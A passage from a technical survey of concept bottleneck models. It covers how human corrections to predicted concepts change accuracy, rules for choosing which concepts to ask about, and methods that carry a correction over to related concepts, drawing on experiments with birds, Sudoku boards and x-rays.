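| CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 84.3 |

With the right concepts, the CBM is less accurate than the black box before corrections but four points more accurate after them, which is within about a point of the ceiling. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first correction. The corrector changes concepts only for robots whose predicted type seems reasonably likely to flip, and the knees need correcting most often. The gain is smaller when the corrector is sometimes wrong.

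The "discovered" list covers only the six foot shapes, out of ten, that occurred in training. It has no entry for the other four, so the CBM stays about two points below the black box even after every correction. The other three designs give the label predictor information from the image beyond the named concepts, so they might have closed this gap. None beat the black box, though the CEM matched it.

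The CEM's vectors contain the missing information. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet, it distinguished pointy feet from flat ones with 99 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar feet and applied to unfamiliar ones was 30 to 90 percent accurate, depending on the training run. The vectors therefore encode unfamiliar feet differently from familiar ones, and the label predictor has learned to use only the familiar encoding.

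In ProbCBM, a correction replaces a vector computed from the image with a fixed one that means "present" or "absent". Training fits these two fixed vectors to the model's own concept detector. If the detector can't recognise knees, for example, the two vectors end up almost identical. The correction then discards information from the image and adds almost none.

Under a second labelling rule, only robots with an open mouth, flat feet and knees are Drents, which is one robot in eight. ProbCBM called every robot a Glorp, which is right 87.5 percent of the time, and allowing up to one true correction per robot did not change its accuracy. With the same help, the standard CBM's accuracy rose from 83.9 to 95.2 percent. In medicine, where the rare class is often the disease, an expert using ProbCBM could see the finding, enter it, and still get the wrong diagnosis.

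ECBM's problem starts in training because it uses the same encoding of the image to detect the concepts and to predict the label. Learning an incomplete list of concepts makes that encoding less useful for predicting the label. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained ECBM without the concept terms in its loss, its accuracy before correction was eight points higher.

### A constraint that removes the gain

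Developers sometimes restrict a label predictor to match what they believe about the task, for example by requiring that a symptom never lower the probability of a disease. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on HasKnees, the concept for whether a robot has knees, to be zero or positive. The true weight is negative, so training set the learned weight to zero. A developer could plausibly make this mistake, because both types of robot can have knees and the model can't detect them.

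On new robots, correcting every concept added only one or two points to the constrained model's accuracy, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate. A routine check without corrections would have missed this. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0 to 91.5 percent, and on new robots the constrained model was more accurate before any corrections because it did not use a concept that it could not predict reliably. A developer who expects people to correct the model should therefore compare versions after correction too, and be careful about dropping a concept just because the model predicts it badly.

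### Work saved on Sudoku boards

Corrections can also reduce the number of cases that a person has to handle in full. Skirzyński and colleagues test this by having a model classify pictures of completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that unit contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true.

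The model can abstain when its probability falls in an uncertain middle range. The developers set this range so that the model should be right on 99 percent of the boards it decides. When it abstains, a person checks the row, column or block that seems most informative, and the model predicts again. Work saved is the share of boards that the model decides minus the average share of concepts that people check. For example, checking three concepts on one board is 3/27, or about 11 percent, of the work of checking it in full. The table shows the standard CBM's results in percent, for clear images (50 pixels per cell) and blurry ones (10 pixels per cell).

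| | No checks | At most 1 | At most 3 | All 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: boards decided | 79.8 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 88.5 |
| Clear: work saved | 79.8 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 74.5 |
| Blurry: boards decided | 58.8 | 64.7 | 70.6 | 88.5 |
| Blurry: work saved | 58.8 | 63.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

Most of the saving comes from using concepts, not from correcting them. The black box decided only 2.6 percent of the clear boards, probably because it had to learn the whole rule at once and was rarely confident enough. The CBM gained two points on clear boards from up to three checks, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

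Corrections matter more on blurry boards. The CBM still classified 98.9 percent of the digits correctly, but one wrong digit can affect a row, a column and a block, and 59 percent of the blurry boards had at least one wrong concept, compared with 25 percent of the clear boards.

Checking every concept can waste effort when the label predictor has not fully learned the rule. Of the clear boards that the CBM had declined, 42 percent stayed undecided even with all 27 concepts correct. It gave boards with two broken constraints a 0.89 probability of being valid, when the correct probability is zero. The CEM learned the rule better and left only 12 percent of its declined boards undecided, so checking every concept raised its work saved from 72.5 to 86.1 percent. If the rule is known in advance, as it is for Sudoku, a developer can write it into the model instead of training the label predictor.

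The benefit also depends on the accuracy target. When the CBM had to be right on only 90 percent of the boards it decided, it handled 99.4 percent of the clear boards without help, which left almost nothing for people to correct.

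## Choosing which concepts to ask about

A radiologist who has one minute for an x-ray may have time to check only two or three of ten findings. Only some checks would change the grade, so it helps if the model can suggest which ones to make. A selection policy is the rule that picks the next concept to ask about. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats this choice separately from the choice of which number to enter for the concept once the person answers.

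Suppose that asking about concept i uses qᵢ of a budget B for each case, measured in minutes or money. An ideal policy would choose the set of concepts that gives the lowest expected loss for that case, among all sets whose qᵢ add up to at most B. Searching all these sets is impractical, since there are 227,920 ways to choose just three of the 112 bird attributes in CUB. The policy also has to choose questions without knowing which predictions are wrong, and only those predictions benefit from correction. Practical policies therefore usually score one concept at a time and ask about the one with the highest score.

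The simplest policy is to ask about the same concepts in the same order for every image, as Koh and colleagues did for knee X-rays. This needs no computation at test time, but it wastes questions on concepts that the model has already predicted well. Other policies use the model's predictions for each image to choose which concepts to ask about. They can also score the remaining concepts again after each answer.

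### Six scoring rules

Shin and colleagues compared six rules. In the table, ŷ is the model's current probability distribution over labels, and ŷᵢ⁰ and ŷᵢ¹ are the distributions it would output with concept i set to 0 or 1. H is entropy, and D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much p differs from q and is zero when they are equal.

| Rule | Score of concept i |
|---|---|
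| Random (RAND) | A random number |
| Uncertainty of the concept (UCP) | H(ĉᵢ) |
| Contribution to the label (CCTP) | Σⱼ abs(ĉᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ), summed over the classes j |
| Expected change in the label distribution (ECTP) | (1 − ĉᵢ)·D(ŷᵢ⁰ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ·D(ŷᵢ¹ ‖ ŷ) |
| Expected decrease in label entropy (EUDTP) | H(ŷ) − [(1 − ĉᵢ)·H(ŷᵢ⁰) + ĉᵢ·H(ŷᵢ¹)] |
| Loss on the concept (LCP) | abs(ĉᵢ − cᵢ) |

UCP first selects concepts with predictions near 0.5, regardless of how much the label depends on them. CCTP multiplies a concept's predicted value by the label's sensitivity to it, so a concept predicted near 0 scores near 0 even if the label depends on it heavily. For example, CCTP would rarely select the bone spur concept when the model has missed a bone spur.

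ECTP and EUDTP both try out the two possible answers and weight each by the probability that the concept encoder assigns to it. ECTP measures how far the label distribution would move, and EUDTP measures how much more certain it would become. The two can disagree when the model is confident. A question that might overturn a confident label can score high on ECTP and below zero on EUDTP, because the expected answer leaves the model less certain than before. (Shin and colleagues print the EUDTP difference the other way round, which would put the least useful concepts first.)

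LCP needs the true value of every concept, so nobody can use it on a new case. Shin and colleagues include it to show how much better a policy might do if it could identify the concepts the model predicted least accurately.

### A worked example

Take a model with two concepts and the label predictor

P(y) = sigmoid(4c₁ + 0.5c₂ − 2).

The concept encoder predicts 0.8 for c₁ and 0.5 for c₂, so P(y) is 0.81. The rules score the two concepts as follows, with entropies and divergences in nats.

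| Rule | c₁ | c₂ | Asks first about |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 0.50 | 0.69 | c₂ |
| CCTP | 0.98 | 0.08 | c₁ |
| ECTP | 0.23 | 0.005 | c₁ |
| EUDTP | 0.15 | 0.0005 | c₁ |
| LCP | 0.2 if present, 0.8 if absent | 0.5 | c₂ if c₁ is present, otherwise c₁ |

UCP picks c₂ because the model's prediction for it is maximally uncertain. But correcting c₂ would only move P(y) from 0.81 to 0.77 or 0.85, and the predicted label would stay the same. If the corrector reports that c₁ is absent, P(y) falls to 0.15 and the label flips. The model assigns this answer a probability of only 0.2, but ECTP still scores c₁ almost 50 times as high as c₂.

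Even LCP can choose a poor concept to ask about. If c₁ is present, its prediction is off by only 0.2, so LCP selects c₂, which has a larger error. Correcting that error makes almost no difference to the label.

### Which rule works best depends on the data

UCP did well on CUB, although this example suggests it would do badly. Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they corrected individual attributes in random order, but only 12 with UCP. After 20 corrections, random order had lowered the error by less than 4 percentage points and UCP by more than 16. Perhaps UCP does well on CUB because many attributes help to separate the 200 species, so an uncertain attribute is often relevant.

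On SkinCon's skin images, ECTP was the best of the rules that do not need the true values, though its advantage over random order was smaller. LCP did exceptionally well on all the datasets in this comparison, which suggests that policies could improve a lot by better detecting the model's mistakes.

The training scheme also changes the ranking. EUDTP beat random order on CUB when Shin and colleagues trained the label predictor on true concept values, but it did worse than random with the sequential scheme and with the joint scheme that passes logits. This may be because the label predictor never trains on true values in those schemes. EUDTP depends on the predictor's outputs when someone sets a concept to "present" or "absent", and those outputs may be poor estimates.

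Shin and colleagues varied how many classes resemble each other in their artificial data. When the classes came in groups of ten with nearly identical concept lists, EUDTP was the best rule after LCP. Without such groups, it did worse than random order. They suggest that EUDTP works better when there are many similar classes because reducing uncertainty about the label is a good way to tell them apart.

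With extremely noisy inputs, UCP performed worse than other rules, probably because a concept encoder that is often wrong also gives unreliable uncertainty estimates. UCP ranks concepts by uncertainty, so it doesn't prioritize mistakes the encoder makes with confidence.

A developer therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a rule. It is safest to compare several rules on held-out data from the intended task, using a model trained the same way as the one to be deployed.

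### Questions about groups

When one answer settles a whole group of attributes, such as all the wing colours, the policy has to choose among groups. Shin and colleagues scored each group by averaging the scores of its concepts. On CUB's 28 groups, UCP halved the error after 7 groups, compared with 11 in random order, a much smaller advantage than for single attributes. CCTP no longer beat random order, and Shin and colleagues suspect that averaging hides the differences between concepts that made the score useful.

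For the same number of corrected attributes, single corrections generally lowered the error more than group corrections did. Attributes within a group reveal overlapping information, and a policy that can move between groups avoids this redundancy. But the number of corrected attributes may not reflect how much work the person does. The 7 groups contain about 28 attributes on average, but a person might need to answer only 7 questions to fill them in. If each group has exactly one true attribute, asking by group probably takes less effort than asking 12 separate yes/no questions.

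### One budget for many cases

Shin and colleagues compared giving every image the same number of concept corrections with sharing one total across a batch of images. Sharing worked at least as well for every rule for choosing concepts, and clearly better for most, because the rule could skip easy images and use the corrections on hard ones.

CCTP gained little from sharing because the label predictor in these experiments was linear. Its sensitivity to each concept was the same for every image, which gave CCTP little basis for identifying the images that needed help. Sharing also requires all the cases to be available before the questions start, so it can't be used in a system that has to give each patient an answer as they arrive.

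### What the computation costs

ECTP and EUDTP must run the label predictor for both values of every concept. With k concepts, this takes 2k + 2 runs in total, compared with one for UCP and three for CCTP. For the 112 bird attributes, this is 226 runs.

The 226 runs of the label predictor take about 7 milliseconds in total, or one percent of the roughly 0.7 seconds that CUB's annotators spent on each attribute. Shin and colleagues measured about 0.03 milliseconds for one run of the label predictor and 19 milliseconds for the concept encoder. When they plotted error against total time instead of the number of corrections, the ranking of the rules did not change. Random order became the better choice only in hypothetical settings where a correction takes little time compared with running the model.

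The cost formula includes one round of scoring per image, so the order in which concepts are asked about does not depend on the answers. Scoring again after each answer would not change the order for UCP on an ordinary CBM, because correcting one concept leaves the other concept predictions unchanged. It could change the order for ECTP and EUDTP, and would take only 7 milliseconds a round.

Some concepts take people longer to annotate than others. When Shin and colleagues used separate annotation times for different concepts, they found that ECTP tends to start with the ones that take longest. Its ranking against random order stayed the same, but a policy that ignores annotation time can evidently favour time-consuming questions.

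### Combining uncertainty, influence and cost

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, put cost into the score itself. Their policy, called CooP (for "Cooperative Prediction"), gives each unasked concept the score

α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction, as in UCP. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted label k:

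abs( E_v [ P(k | cᵢ = v) ] − P(k) ),

where v is a possible answer, weighted by its predicted probability, and both terms include the answers received so far. CooP rescales each part to run from 0 to 1. The developers choose α, β and γ by trying out combinations on validation data. The policy asks about the concept with the highest score, writes in the answer, recomputes the label, and scores the remaining concepts again until the next question would exceed the budget. It therefore adapts both to the image and to the answers.

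The influence term takes the absolute value after averaging over the answers, so a possible rise in the label's probability and a possible fall offset each other. If the probability were a linear function of a concept's value, they would cancel exactly and the influence would be zero, however steep the line. In the worked example above, the influence is 0.057 for c₁ and 0.003 for c₂, so the term still ranks c₁ first, but only because the sigmoid is curved. ECTP avoids this cancellation because a divergence is never negative.

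Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, on the OAI knee x-rays, and on CheXpert, a set of chest x-rays in which the model predicts whether the image is normal from 13 findings. They compared it with four other policies:

- random order
- a fixed "greedy" order, which starts with the concept that helps most on average in validation data, then adds the one that helps most given the first, and so on
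- a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which features to acquire
- a "skyline" that uses the true label to pick the most helpful concept at each step, and so estimates the best that any policy could do

The greedy order beat random order on all three datasets, and CooP beat the greedy order. The paper reports CooP's gain from five questions as 5 to 10 percent over competitive baselines in the abstract, but 20 to 25 percent over any fixed order in the results. On CUB, a score using only uncertainty or only influence beat the greedy order, and combining the two did better than either. The reinforcement learning policy was slightly ahead of CooP on the knee x-rays after the first few questions, but no better than random order on the chest x-rays. The skyline was well ahead of everything else, so there is probably room for better policies.

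CooP's choices also look sensible on individual pictures, but only if the corrector knows more than the picture shows. For one bird, the greedy order selected bill shape and wing colour, which are easy to see. CooP selected the underside of the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The simulated corrector could supply these because its answers came from the species list, but a person looking at the same picture might not be able to. In a clinic, such questions could still make sense because a doctor can examine the patient or order another image.

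For the chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues asked experts how hard each finding is to label and set the costs at 1, 3 or 10. Some findings, such as a support device in the patient's body, are obvious to anyone, while others require a radiologist. For the bird and knee datasets, they drew random costs between 1 and 7. On all three datasets, CooP performed better for the same total cost with the cost term in its score than without it.

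Evaluators can also account for the effort of checking concepts when they judge the result. The work-saved measure that Skirzyński and colleagues use for Sudoku subtracts the share of concepts that people check. Every check counts the same by default, but a developer can set different weights if some concepts take longer to verify.

The policy could instead divide the expected change in the label's probability by the cost of the question, so the developer wouldn't have to choose a weight such as γ. But this can select the wrong question when the budget is small. In the worked example, the expected size of the change in P(y) is 0.21 for c₁ and 0.04 for c₂. Suppose c₁ costs 10, c₂ costs 1, and the budget is 10. The ratio is 0.021 for c₁ and 0.04 for c₂, so the policy selects c₂ first. That leaves a budget of 9, which is too small for c₁, the only question that could have changed the label.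 This cannot happen when every question costs the same.

### Asking for the most information

A related line of work starts without any predicted concepts and builds up the label from answers alone, much like the game of twenty questions. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, use a method called information pursuit, which Geman and Jedynak introduced in 1996. At each step it asks the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with the label, given the answers so far:

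next question = argmax over q of I(q(X); Y | answers so far).

Mutual information is the expected decrease in the label's entropy. EUDTP is based on the same idea, but mutual information is computed from a joint probability model of the answers and the label, so it can never be negative. EUDTP can be negative because a CBM's current label prediction need not equal the average of its predictions under the two possible answers.

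The method stops when no remaining question would add much information, or when one label is almost certain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues would ideally minimise the average number of questions needed for a given accuracy, but that problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The method instead takes the shortcut of picking the best next question each time. If the input determines the label and the list contains every yes/no question whose answer the label determines, this shortcut needs on average at most one more question than the best strategy. Nobody had proved such a guarantee for realistic lists.

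On CUB, the method asked an average of 14.7 of the 312 possible questions and identified 76.73 percent of the birds, compared with 76.80 percent with all 312 answers. An ordinary decision tree reached 68.8 percent. For one photograph of a great crested flycatcher, five answers narrowed the candidates to four species, and after nine the model was 99 percent confident.

A neural network that looked at the photograph, though, gave the answers, not a person. The experiment therefore shows how few answers are needed to reproduce the full list's result, but does not measure how much a human corrector adds. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that Branson and colleagues had already used information pursuit in 2010 to identify birds by questioning a human user, assuming for simplicity that the answers are independent once the species is known.

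Information pursuit also does not use a CBM's initial prediction for each concept, so its first question is the same for every picture. Because a person correcting a CBM can skip concepts the model has already recognised, a policy for corrections should need fewer questions than information pursuit.

The original method is slow because it has to draw many samples from its probability model at each step. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead train one network to choose the next question and another to predict the label from any set of answers. If both networks were perfect, this method would choose the same questions as the original. On images of handwritten digits, a step took 0.11 seconds instead of 47.

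The accuracy comparison used the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of questions, where 1 would be perfect. On CUB, the original version scored 0.736, the fast version 0.716, the better of two reinforcement learning methods 0.695, and choosing questions at random 0.557.

They also tested the fast version on diagnosis from symptoms. On one set of simulated patients with 200 possible diseases, it was right 68.1 percent of the time after 20 questions, compared with 55.6 percent for an approach based on a probability model. On two datasets with only about 500 training cases each, the probability model was slightly better (72.6 percent versus 70.6 percent on one of them), so the networks seem to need a fair amount of data.

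Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models that question a user. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) replaces entropy with the average size of a prediction set, a list of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Good questions are those expected to shorten the list. This measure requires fewer assumptions about how reliable the model's probabilities are. In a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient, the method was about as accurate as a model that received all the information at once.

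### Choosing combinations of concepts

All the rules so far score concepts one at a time, so they can miss concepts that matter only together. For example, if a label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is true, asking about either concept alone may seem worthless. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) look for such combinations with FIGS-BD, a method that approximates the label predictor with a set of small decision trees.

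FIGS-BD first rounds every predicted concept to "on" or "off". It then trains decision trees to imitate the original label predictor, so that their outputs add up to a score for each class. For a given image, each tree follows one path of at most three concepts and adds that path's contribution to the class scores. FIGS-BD ranks the paths by how much their contributions vary across the classes, since a path that adds the same amount to every class cannot change which class scores highest. The corrector then checks all the concepts on the highest-ranked path.

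Before any correction, the trees were right 75.9 percent of the time on CUB, compared with 79.8 percent for the linear label predictor they imitated. With corrections, they overtook the linear predictor after three paths on CUB and after one on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species appears against a different background at test time. On TravelingBirds, the trees were as accurate after seven paths as the linear predictor was after 30.

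These comparisons change both which concepts are corrected and what form the values take. The trees receive zeros and ones, while the linear predictor receives percentiles of its training values, and Shen and colleagues attribute part of the gain to this difference. In a more controlled test, they kept the linear predictor and changed only which concepts to correct. The paths chosen by FIGS-BD still raised accuracy much more than a ranking based on the linear weights. However, seven paths can include up to 21 concepts, so the curves understate the effort required if each concept must be checked separately.

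Shen and colleagues also tested the rankings on news articles and restaurant reviews. Three PhD students labelled the concepts in a small set of texts that the model had misclassified. FIGS-BD corrected more of the wrong predictions than the other rankings did, and in fewer steps. Ranking by linear weights did worse than random order. The model predicted five stars for one four-star review because it relied too much on "customer expectations", which the text didn't mention, and only FIGS-BD pointed to that concept. Since the test included only misclassified texts, it doesn't measure how often the suggested checks would make a correct prediction wrong.

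### Fixed orders in 2026

Some recent work returns to fixed orders and trains the model around them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank the concepts once, before training. Each step adds the concept with the highest value of

I(cᵢ; y) − average of I(cᵢ; cⱼ) over the concepts j already chosen.

The first term rewards concepts that are informative about the label. The second penalises concepts that repeat what the list already contains, so "red chest" is not added after "red breast". Chen and colleagues then train separate label predictors on the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 24, and so on up to the full list.

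Having several label predictors improved accuracy considerably. After 16 corrections on CUB, the predictor that uses only those 16 concepts was right 88.7 percent of the time. The predictor for the full list, which receives the same corrections plus the model's guesses for the other 96 concepts, was right 83.0 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to mixing definite corrected values with uncertain predicted ones.

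Their ranking beat random order on all three datasets, but they did not compare it with any policy that adapts to the image. Their most striking result was nearly perfect accuracy after three corrections on CelebA, a collection of faces with 40 yes/no attributes. This result calls for caution because the label, "attractive", was one of the 40 attributes. That leaves 39 for the concepts, yet the paper counts 40. If the label was among them, the ranking would have put it at or near the top, and correcting it would have revealed the answer.

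Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem on how the number of corrections grows with the length K of the concept list. They assume that each level of the list is r times as long as the one before, and that the probability of needing a level is multiplied by γ, a factor below 1, from one level to the next. The expected number of corrections then stays constant if rγ is below 1, grows with log K if rγ equals 1, and grows as K^(1 + log_r γ) if rγ is above 1. They highlight the logarithmic case in the abstract, but they estimate γ at 0.9636 for CUB. If that is the factor per level and the levels double in length, the number of corrections grows roughly as K^0.95, almost as fast as the list itself.

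A fixed order can also help by steering the corrector away from bad questions. *TRACE* (2026) describes a CBM that assesses how glioblastoma, a brain cancer, responds to treatment. The developers ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one had helped and compared this order with a random one. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each of the four classes equal weight. With the ranked order, corrections didn't improve the score, which stayed at 0.481 from zero to six corrections. With random order, it fell to 0.392.

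The developer can also make questions more useful earlier, when deciding which concepts to include in the model. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on agents that play simple games and choose actions based on concepts. The researchers trained the agents only briefly, so that they would need help, and then corrected a random subset of concepts. Agents earned the highest rewards after correction when their concepts had been selected for relevance to decisions. The advantage over the best alternative was 87 percent in one game but only 0.5 percent in another. A variant of the selection method that also accounted for how accurately the model could predict each concept sometimes did worse once corrections were allowed, because its concepts were selected to suit errors that the corrections removed.

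## Extending a correction to related concepts and similar inputs

In a standard CBM, a correction can contradict the concepts it leaves unchanged. If the model gives "wing is brown" a probability of 0.7 and a user sets "wing is black" to 1, the label predictor receives concept values for a wing that is black and probably also brown. Setting all the wing colours at once avoids this contradiction, but related concepts often belong to different groups. In the yellow warbler example from *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), correcting the bird's main colour to yellow should also make a yellow crown more likely.

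Propagation means updating the uncorrected concepts given the corrected ones. For each concept i outside the corrected set S, a model with propagation replaces the prediction ĉᵢ with an estimate of

P(cᵢ = 1 | x, c_S),

the probability of the concept given both the image and the corrected values. The label predictor then uses the corrected values together with these updated predictions.

If the model knew these probabilities exactly, propagation would reduce the expected log loss on concept i by

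H(cᵢ | x) − H(cᵢ | x, c_S) = I(cᵢ; c_S | x).

Mutual information is never negative, so exact propagation cannot make the concept predictions worse on average, though it can on individual images. The formula also shows that propagation helps only if the concepts remain dependent after seeing the image. If the photograph leaves no doubt about the crown's colour, learning the bird's main colour adds nothing, even if the two colours often occur together. Propagation should help most when the model is unsure about several related concepts, for example because the bird is in shadow.

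### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi and colleagues built propagation into a hard CBM by predicting the concepts in sequence. They point out that a model which predicts each concept separately cannot express that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to an animal with both. Their autoregressive model uses the image and all the earlier concepts to predict the next one:

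P(c | x) = P(c₁ | x) · P(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · P(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_(k−1)).

When a model predicts concepts in sequence, correcting one concept directly affects the later ones. Updating the earlier ones is harder because the model predicted them without the corrected value. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes the solution as importance-weighted sampling, which draws many possible concept lists and gives more weight to those that fit the correction.

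Suppose the model first gives "brown wing" a probability of 0.5, then gives "black wing" a probability of 0.1 if the wing is brown and 0.9 if it is not. When a corrector marks "black wing" as present, the concept lists with a brown wing get a weight of 0.1 and the others get 0.9, so the probability of a brown wing falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

The autoregressive model is slow because it samples one concept after another. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that it took 15 times as long as a standard hard CBM to process the CUB test images. Sequential sampling would also slow down joint training, so they trained the model's label predictor separately on true concept values.

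### A joint normal distribution over the logits

The stochastic CBM (SCBM) that Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose predicts all the concepts together. For each image, the concept encoder outputs a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the logits vary together:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)).

To predict a label, the model draws 100 vectors of logits from this distribution. It turns each logit into a probability, uses that probability to draw a 0 or 1, passes the zeros and ones to the label predictor, and averages the results.

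When someone corrects the concepts in S, the model moves their logits to new values η′_S. The standard formula for a conditional normal distribution then gives the new means of the other logits:

μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (η′_S − μ_S).

Suppose the two concepts are "yellow breast" and "yellow belly", with mean logits of −0.4 and −0.2, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The model gives both a probability slightly below one half. A corrector says that the breast is yellow, and the model moves the first logit to 1.6, a shift of 2.0. The second mean becomes −0.2 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.4, so the probability of a yellow belly rises from 0.45 to 0.80. The correction also reduces the variance of the second logit from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

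(These are the probabilities at the mean logits. Averaging over the whole distribution gives 0.46 and 0.79.)

The covariance can also be negative. If the two concepts rarely occurred together and had a covariance of −0.8, the second concept's mean would fall to −1.8 and its probability to 0.14. In this way, confirming that a wing is black can lower the predicted probability that it is brown.

### How far to move the corrected logit

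The size of the update depends on the chosen value, which is 1.6 in the example. The percentile rule that Koh and colleagues used can shift the other concepts in the wrong direction. If the model already gives the yellow breast a logit of 3.0 and the 95th percentile in training is 1.6, confirming that the breast is yellow lowers its logit by 1.4, and the probability of a yellow belly falls from 0.45 to 0.21.

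Too large a shift is also a problem. If the model moved the breast's logit from −0.4 to 10, the belly's mean would rise to 8.1, and the model would predict a yellow belly almost regardless of what the image showed.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the logits that make the corrector's answers most likely. They require each logit to move towards its true value and the new values to stay inside a 99 percent confidence region around the predicted means. On CUB this worked better than the percentile rule.

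For a single correction, the confidence region allows a shift of up to 2.58 standard deviations, and the model always makes the full shift, however likely it had rated the correct value. If the variances and the covariance are the same, confirming a yellow breast that the model rated 95 percent likely shifts the belly prediction as much as correcting one that it rated 40 percent likely.

Bayes' rule would treat these cases differently. In an SCBM, a concept with a logit of −0.4 is still present 40 percent of the time, so learning that it is present is only weak evidence of a high logit. The table compares the rules for the breast and the belly.

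| How the model handles "the breast is yellow" | Breast logit | Belly logit | Probability of yellow belly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Sets the breast's logit to 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Uses the 99 percent region | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Applies Bayes' rule to the answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The confidence region thus produces a much stronger update than the model's probabilities justify. This may still work well in practice, since those probabilities are only estimates, but it makes mistakes more likely when an input breaks the usual correlation between two concepts.

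### What stochastic CBMs gain

Modelling the dependencies did not reduce accuracy before correction. On CUB, the SCBM identified 69.9 percent of the birds, compared with 67.7 percent for a hard CBM. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues corrected the most uncertain concepts first, the SCBM's concept and task accuracy rose faster than those of the hard CBM, the autoregressive model or a concept embedding model, and the advantage was clear after only a few corrections. The autoregressive model caught up only when nearly all the concepts were correct, probably because its label predictor had trained on true concept values.

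The comparison with the concept embedding model is less informative because the researchers trained it without the simulated corrections its developers normally use. They left these out so that no model was trained specifically for interventions.

More accurate concepts did not always lead to more accurate class predictions. Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the SCBM on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using 143 concepts written by a language model and labeled by an image-text model. When they corrected concepts in random order, the first few corrections improved the SCBM's concept predictions without a matching gain in task accuracy. They suspect that the automatic concept labels are too noisy.

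The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of concepts. It has 6,328 distinct entries per image for CUB's 112 concepts, and almost 400,000 for a list of 892 concepts the researchers used on another dataset.

Marcou and colleagues include the residual channel in the same distribution. On the version of CUB with only 22 concepts, their model identified 68.2 percent of the birds before any correction, while the SCBM identified 49.0 percent. With every concept corrected, their model passed 90 percent, and a linear classifier given only the 22 true values reached 84.9 percent. The channel therefore still contributed useful information after the corrections.

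Marcou and colleagues also describe a limit of any model of this kind. Two quantities can vary together across images because their predicted means do, yet have almost no covariance within a single image, so conditioning on one barely changes the other.

### Adding a realignment network

A developer who already has a trained CBM can add propagation without changing it. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a small separate network that takes a partly corrected list of concepts and outputs an improved list. It works as follows:

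1. The selection policy picks a concept, and the corrector supplies its true value.
2. The realignment network receives all the corrected values so far, together with the CBM's original predictions for the other concepts.
3. It outputs new predictions for the uncorrected concepts, while the corrected ones keep the values that the person entered.
4. The policy uses the new predictions to choose the next question. After the last correction, the label predictor receives the updated list.

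The researchers train the network by simulating this process on the training data and penalising the difference between each updated list and the true concepts. This requires no annotations beyond those used to train the CBM. The network's only information about a particular bird comes from the concept values, because it does not receive the image.

Singhi and colleagues tested it on CUB and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animals with 85 concepts. The table shows roughly how many corrections a sequentially trained CBM needed. On CUB, one correction covers a whole group of attributes.

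| Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| CUB: concept loss falls to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| CUB: 93.9 percent task accuracy | 24 | 16 |
| AwA2: concept loss falls to a tenth | More than 60 | 16 |
| AwA2: 98 percent task accuracy | 19 | 12 |

The concept predictions improved much more than the label predictions, probably because the label predictor can often identify an animal even when some concepts are wrong.

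Part of the gain comes from better choices of which concepts to ask about. After realignment, a concept that can be inferred from earlier answers is no longer uncertain, so the policy selects a different one. When Singhi and colleagues kept the realigned concepts but ordered the questions by the original predictions, corrections helped considerably less.

The network also adapts to the order of corrections it sees in training. A network trained with the most uncertain concepts corrected first still helped when corrections came in random order, but less than one trained on random order. This could matter in a clinic, where doctors may correct whatever they notice first.

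A more complicated network with a memory of all earlier corrections gained little over the simple one. Feeding each realigned list back into the network for the next step was slightly worse than starting again from the CBM's original predictions.

### Finding the combination that fits best

A normal distribution describes dependencies between pairs of logits, and each shift is linear. It cannot fully represent a rule such as "exactly one of these five colours is present". Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use neural networks that can learn more complex relations. Their model, ECBM, gives every combination of image x, concepts c and label y an energy, which is lower when the three fit together better:

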